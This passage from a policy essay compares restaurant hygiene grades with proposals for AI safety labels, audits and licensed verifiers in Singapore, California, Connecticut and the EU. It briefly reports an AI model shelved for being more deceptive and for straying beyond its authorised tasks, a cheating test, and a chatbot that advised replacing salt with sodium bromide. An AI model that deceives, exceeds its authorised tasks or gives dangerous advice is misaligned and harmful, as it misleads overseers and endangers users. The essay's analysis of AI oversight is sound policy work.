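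The levels measure confidence in the audit, which customers could easily mistake for safety. A careless company whose level-four audit found serious faults could display a higher level than a careful company with only a level-one audit. Similarly, printing "the inspector spent three hours in the kitchen" beside a restaurant's grade would help customers judge how far to trust the grade, but a hurried customer might take the longer inspection as a sign of a better restaurant.

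A higher level also takes longer, so the result is more likely to be out of date by the time it appears. Continuous access would help, because inspectors who already know the company could examine a new version without starting again.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector?

Restaurant owners can't choose their health inspectors, but the Indian state of Gujarat required certain factory owners to hire a private auditor every year to measure their plants' pollution and report it to the regulator. An owner who disliked an auditor's results could hire someone else the next year. An experiment there measured how much this choice mattered.

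*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the regulator, at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

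Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, like the scores of exactly 90 in San Diego.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the change can't be explained by better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. The reports went to a regulator who could punish the plants, and there was no label for the public.

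The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements helped most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI model, and even an honest AI auditor may reach the wrong answer. But the trial is strong evidence that auditors tell the truth less often when their income depends on the company they audit.

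AI companies currently choose their own inspectors, which creates a conflict of interest. METR reduced this conflict by taking no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of the models. It relies on donations and was seeking about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). But it still needs the companies' permission to do that work, so it could lose access over an unfavorable finding, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose a fee. There is no public evidence that this risk has softened METR's findings.

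Developers could pay into a central fund that a public body would use to hire inspectors and have a second team repeat some of the inspectors' tests. Assigning inspectors at random would be harder, because few organisations can do this work and some specialise in one kind of risk. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Under any such plan, the inspected company should no longer be able to replace an inspector it dislikes.

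### A release that OpenAI stopped

An inspection can change what a company does even if the public never sees a grade. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

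The failed test kept the model off the market, which was closer to closing a restaurant than to giving it a C. No customer had to read a label or switch to a competitor. The consequence was also clearer than any that followed a grade in the *AI Safety Index*.

But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. Another company could have released a similar model, or lowered its standard until the model passed. Outsiders also can't tell how many other models narrowly passed. Tests before release can prevent harm only if they detect it, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 failed to do so.

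OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it did best on Gray Swan's cheating test. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but an outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's result on the same test to know how much changed.

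## Which proposals for public AI labels fit the restaurant evidence?

Connecticut's plan for state-approved private verifiers fits the restaurant evidence better than the other proposals for public AI labels. An outsider would check each model and recheck it after a major change, whereas most of the other proposals let companies measure themselves or withhold a bad result. But Connecticut's plan is voluntary, and developers would choose their own verifiers.

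Even a close copy of a restaurant grade might not suit AI, because AI can hurt people who never chose to use it and can do so in ways nobody has seen before.

### Where the comparison is weak

Customers have less reason to avoid an AI model with weak safeguards than a restaurant with a C, because the restaurant mostly endangers the diner while the model may endanger other people. A poor grade could even attract people who want help with a scam by showing them which model to try. To protect bystanders, officials need the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, just as food inspectors can close a kitchen.

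Food inspectors also know what to look for. Scientists worked out long ago which temperatures let bacteria grow, so an inspector with a thermometer can find a problem before anybody gets ill. AI is harder to inspect, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). Some risks are easy to name, such as a model behaving badly in a hospital, and inspectors can test for them. Others may come from abilities or uses that nobody predicted, so inspectors can't write tests for them. Another company may also adapt the model and accidentally weaken its safeguards, which a test of the original would miss.

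A grade may also be a poor measure of a known danger if that danger is rare. Restaurant grades mostly add up common faults, and in Tennessee the restaurants that had outbreaks scored as well as the rest. An AI grade based on everyday harmful answers could improve every year while the risk of a catastrophe grew, because more capable models can do more damage. An AI system with a severe hazard should therefore fail regardless of its other marks, just as a severe hazard can close a Los Angeles restaurant that has a B.

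Leading AI developers are easier to inspect than restaurants because there are so few of them. Los Angeles County has more than 20,000 restaurants, while a regulator could keep a permanent team at each leading AI company. Copies of the same model are identical, so one test can cover millions of users, whereas each branch of a restaurant chain needs its own inspection. Inspectors can also repeat a test on a model a thousand times, which would be impractical in a restaurant kitchen.

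But having so few developers makes a grade less useful to customers. If all the leading models share a weakness, customers who see the bad grades have no better model to switch to.

### Nobody counts most AI harm

*Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, published in July 2026 by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, includes an example of everyday harm. In a case reported in 2025, a man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital. If he had caught salmonella in California, his doctor or the laboratory would have had to report it. No similar rule covers bad advice from a chatbot, and his hospital record might not mention the chatbot.

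Volunteers collect news stories about such cases in the AI Incident Database, but they miss any harm that journalists don't hear about. Ho and colleagues checked whether the Los Angeles grade cards reduced harm, but researchers can't do the same for an AI label without better records.

Gailmard and colleagues, including the same Daniel Ho, propose an official reporting system like those for medicines and transport accidents. The government would decide which events count, who must report them, how soon, and who can see the reports. Companies would have to report only severe, narrowly defined events, while reports of lesser harm would be voluntary. They worry that a broader duty would discourage people from reporting or overwhelm officials with poor reports.

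California's SB 53 already includes a narrow version of incident reporting. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and members of the public can report them too (Governor of California, 2025). Such incidents include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, but not ordinary bad advice like the salt recommendation. A state report in November 2026 recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

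Raw incident counts on a label could mislead customers. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and 100 reported injuries, while another has 10 million users and 10 reported injuries. The second has fewer reports but ten times as many per user. A company that searches hard for problems will also report more of them, just as health agencies with better complaint records reported more outbreaks. If a label punished companies for the incidents they reported, their staff would have a reason to stop looking for problems.

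### Security labels on routers and cameras

Singapore and the United States have both designed labels for internet-connected devices. These devices are more like AI systems than restaurants are, because customers can't see the faults in them and manufacturers keep updating their software.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its four-level label in 2020. The lower two levels rely mainly on the manufacturer's declaration, and the upper two require tests by an approved laboratory. The scheme is voluntary for most devices but compulsory for home routers, which criminals can take over to attack other people. Routers must reach Level 2 by 2027, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), from the ruling party's publication Petir.

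Singapore lets customers choose how secure many of their devices are, but sets a minimum for one type of device that can easily harm strangers. AI regulators could do the same. However, a manufacturer can reach Level 2 without a laboratory test, so the new rule raises the standard more than it improves how devices are checked.

The US Cyber Trust Mark shows how long a voluntary label can take to reach customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the programme in March 2024. It conditionally approved eleven organisations to issue the label and chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, to lead them. It paused the programme in June 2025 over UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports. UL stepped down in December 2025.

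The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) names the replacement, an industry group called the ioXt Alliance. The selection came in April 2026, more than two years after the programme began, and the FCC was still talking about finalising how the programme would work. An AI label could have the same trouble, because few organisations can test leading models and many of them have ties to the companies that make those models.

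### How people respond to technology labels

In 2023 Scharowski and colleagues studied certification labels for AI by interviewing 12 people and surveying 302 others. The labels increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the AI was making a high-stakes decision.

That is encouraging only if the label is accurate. The survey measured how people reacted to a label, so it can't show whether they would notice an undeserved one. Customers had good reason to distrust sites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, but the seal probably reassured many of them anyway. The interviews also suggested that labels are better at easing worries about personal data than worries about how well the AI works.

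Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would pay for better security and privacy in connected devices. The 180 participants, who had a financial reason to answer honestly, would pay significantly more for a device with better practices on its label. The largest premium was for cloud storage that didn't identify the user. The smallest was for an extra login step, mainly because people found it a nuisance.

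A label might well persuade people to pay for protections that benefit them personally, but neither study shows that they would pay more for a chatbot that refuses to help someone else make a weapon.

### Singapore's chatbot info card

Singapore announced plans in 2024 for safety labels on generative AI apps, like the labels on medicines. In May 2026, the digital ministry told a member of parliament that it was still exploring "nutrition labels" (MDDI, 2026). The result, two months later, was a voluntary "chatbot info card" that companies write themselves.

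A company's card should cover what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. IMDA chose these topics after interviewing local users. The card needs at least one specific, useful statement on each topic, such as a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors, with advice to check important answers. "We take safety seriously" would not count. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card when they first open the chatbot.

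The rules on timing are good. IMDA wants companies to publish a dated card by launch, even for a trial version, and to update it when a different model, a change to the filters or a new feature significantly affects users. A card that followed this advice would stay more current than most restaurant grades.

But companies don't have to publish any test scores, and nobody has to check what they write. A company could meet the minimum requirements for the card's contents with four true sentences. If every company warns that its chatbot makes mistakes, the warning won't help customers choose between chatbots, just as an A doesn't help diners choose between San Diego restaurants that all have one.

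IMDA's best defence is that chatbots are too varied for one safety threshold. A companion app for lonely people and an airline's booking assistant pose different risks, so a single score could mislead. A published promise also gives critics something specific to check. This is a good reason to have the card, but it makes the card more like a set of instructions than a grade.

Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and several other organisations said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following six to twelve months, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than promising to publish a card. In IMDA's *Annex*, DBS, a Singaporean bank that helped with the guidelines, praised their flexibility.

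### Ratings like those for films

An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, proposes voluntary ratings for AI systems, modelled on American film ratings. Developers would submit their systems to an independent body, which might rate one "child-safe" and another "expert-verified" for legal or medical use. The proposal responds to state laws on AI companions, which followed lawsuits over two teenagers' suicides. The article argues that conflicting state laws would be especially expensive for small companies.

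Film-style categories are easy to understand, and a parent may find "child-safe" more helpful than a C+. But raters can watch a whole film, and it stays the same afterward, whereas they can't read every conversation a chatbot might have, and its developer may change it after the rating. A developer whose product failed could also leave it unrated.

The article addresses the possible objection that the plan is "certification theater" by noting that the rating body would publish and update its criteria, and that state attorneys general could sue companies that misuse a rating. Developers, consumer advocates and others would share control of the body, serving temporary, staggered terms.

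These safeguards would help against false ratings, but not against missing ones. Film ratings have more effect because cinemas use them to decide whom to admit. App stores could do something similar by keeping unrated companion apps off children's accounts. A missing rating would then cost the developer money, even if parents never noticed. The idea is still a proposal, and the article leaves open who would issue the ratings.

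### Private verifiers with a state licence

Under this model, the government approves private organisations to check AI systems, and developers choose whether to take part. Supporters call the approved bodies independent verification organisations. *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for the idea, describes the developers' reward as a "gold standard" seal.

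California passed a much weaker version. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), certified companies were to get some protection from liability in return for meeting a higher standard of care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Restaurants have no such protection, and it would be odd for an A grade to make it harder for a diner with food poisoning to sue.

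The governor signed the final law in September 2026 without that presumption. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a court consider an audit without treating it as decisive. The law creates no seal and requires no developer to hire a verifier. The state has until January 2028 to write the rules for approving verifiers and must publish a statement that those rules don't endorse any AI system.

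California's verifiers may take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this rule is too weak, because a company can still replace a strict verifier the following year.

Connecticut's governor signed a more detailed plan in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). It sets up a pilot programme with up to five verifiers from October 2027 to March 2031. Verifiers must propose a definition of acceptable risk, ways to measure it, and targets, as the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains in its analysis of the bill. They must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and for suspending its verification.

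A developer can use its verification as evidence if somebody sues over an injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the verifier checked. It can't do so if it misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Verification gives it no defence against the state's attorney general. With these limits, developers still get some reward for taking part, but a careless company doesn't get much protection.

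The weakest point is that developers can shop around for a verifier. Suppose each of the five verifiers has a 40% chance of passing a borderline model, independently of the others. A developer who tried all five would have a 92% chance of at least one pass. In practice, some verifiers may cover different risks, so a developer might have fewer to choose from.

In a statement published by Fathom, Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who supports this approach, argues that the government sets the safety goals and experts check whether companies meet them. Connecticut can withdraw a verifier's approval if its process is misleading, or if a verified AI model causes harm because the verifier's methods were deficient. A verifier that passes everyone therefore risks its business. This is a reasonable safeguard, although the state may discover a lenient verifier only after somebody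 gets hurt. Verifiers in Connecticut also propose their own definition of acceptable risk, so the state will have to examine their applications carefully.

Other governments are considering compulsory checks. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois's AISMA as the only American AI law that requires outside audits. A draft federal bill would make large frontier developers hire licensed verifiers, and Virginia is studying the idea. The November report in California goes further, recommending that the state set minimum standards, require independent tests throughout a model's development and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposed powers would resemble a food inspector's.

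### The CE mark

Toys and kettles sold in Europe carry a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. The AI Act extends the mark to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan.

For most of these uses, the developer checks its own system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the mark. Some systems need an outside assessor, including AI in many medical devices. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial change and list most of these systems in an EU database. National authorities can order an unsafe system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

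The mark has no grades. Every high-risk system legally on sale should carry the same two letters, so a customer can't use them to find the safer of two products. With self-assessment, the mark's reliability also depends on how well the authorities check it, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that a weak enforcer will miss many violations.

Supporters can fairly reply that the mark is a minimum requirement for selling a product and was never meant to help customers compare products. A minimum requirement is better suited than a grade to preventing harm to bystanders. A job applicant can't choose which software an employer uses, so a grade would help the applicant little, but a rule that keeps bad software off the market might help a great deal.

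There isn't much experience with the mark on AI yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

### A grade on a nutrition label

A nutrition label works because everyone agrees on the units. A laboratory can measure the sugar in 100 grams of cereal, and a shopper can compare that figure with another cereal's. AI has no such agreed units, so designers of "nutrition labels" for AI have to choose what to measure and how to combine the results.

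*AI scoring beyond technical performance*, by Keeley and Noothout of the design company CLEVER°FRANKE, proposes a triangle with separate grades from A to F for performance, sustainability and ethics. People would see it where they choose a model, such as in a menu or a browser extension, with a link to more detail. Dai and Luca's work on Yelp suggests this is a good place for it, since hygiene scores affected customers more when they appeared on a page people were already using.

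Keeping the three grades separate also prevents a model's speed from masking a poor ethics grade, as it could in an average. But the ethics grade would cover bias, privacy and openness, so a model could earn an A in all three areas and still help somebody make a weapon. Keeley and Noothout accept that comparable measurements would take a lot of research and that a top model could be out of date within months. They present the label as a way to start a public discussion, which it could do before the measurements exist. Their example grades are invented, so it is too early to use the label to choose a product.

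### The proposals side by side

The table puts the same questions to each proposal, with the Los Angeles restaurant grade for comparison.

| Label | Who measures? | How often? | Must the business show a poor result? | Can customers verify it? | Do results vary? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade (Los Angeles) | County inspector | One to three times a year | Yes | Yes, with the inspection report | Yes, though high scores are common | A worse card, or closure for a serious hazard |
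| Singapore's info card | The company | After significant changes; yearly review suggested | No | Only some statements | In wording only | Nothing automatic |
| Film-style rating | Independent raters | Not settled | No | Partly, if the criteria are public | Yes, by audience and use | The product can stay unrated |
| Connecticut's verifiers | Private body approved by the state | After material changes, with continuing checks | No | Partly; developers must take part openly | Verified or not | The verifier can suspend its approval |
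| CE mark | Usually the developer | Before sale and after substantial changes | No; failing systems may not go on sale | Partly, through an EU database | No | Fines or removal from the market |
| A-to-F label | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly, through a shared database | Yes, on three scales | A low grade |

None of the five AI proposals requires a company to display a bad result. Evidence from England and Maricopa County suggests this is a serious gap, because customers there could learn little from a missing grade. Connecticut could partly close it by requiring verifiers to publish every refusal and suspension. A developer that tried five verifiers and passed once would then have four failures on the public record.

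The state could also try the Gujarat reforms, such as assigning verifiers at random. It must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, and that evaluation could test whether these changes make verifiers stricter. But the results will be hard to interpret if only a few developers volunteer.
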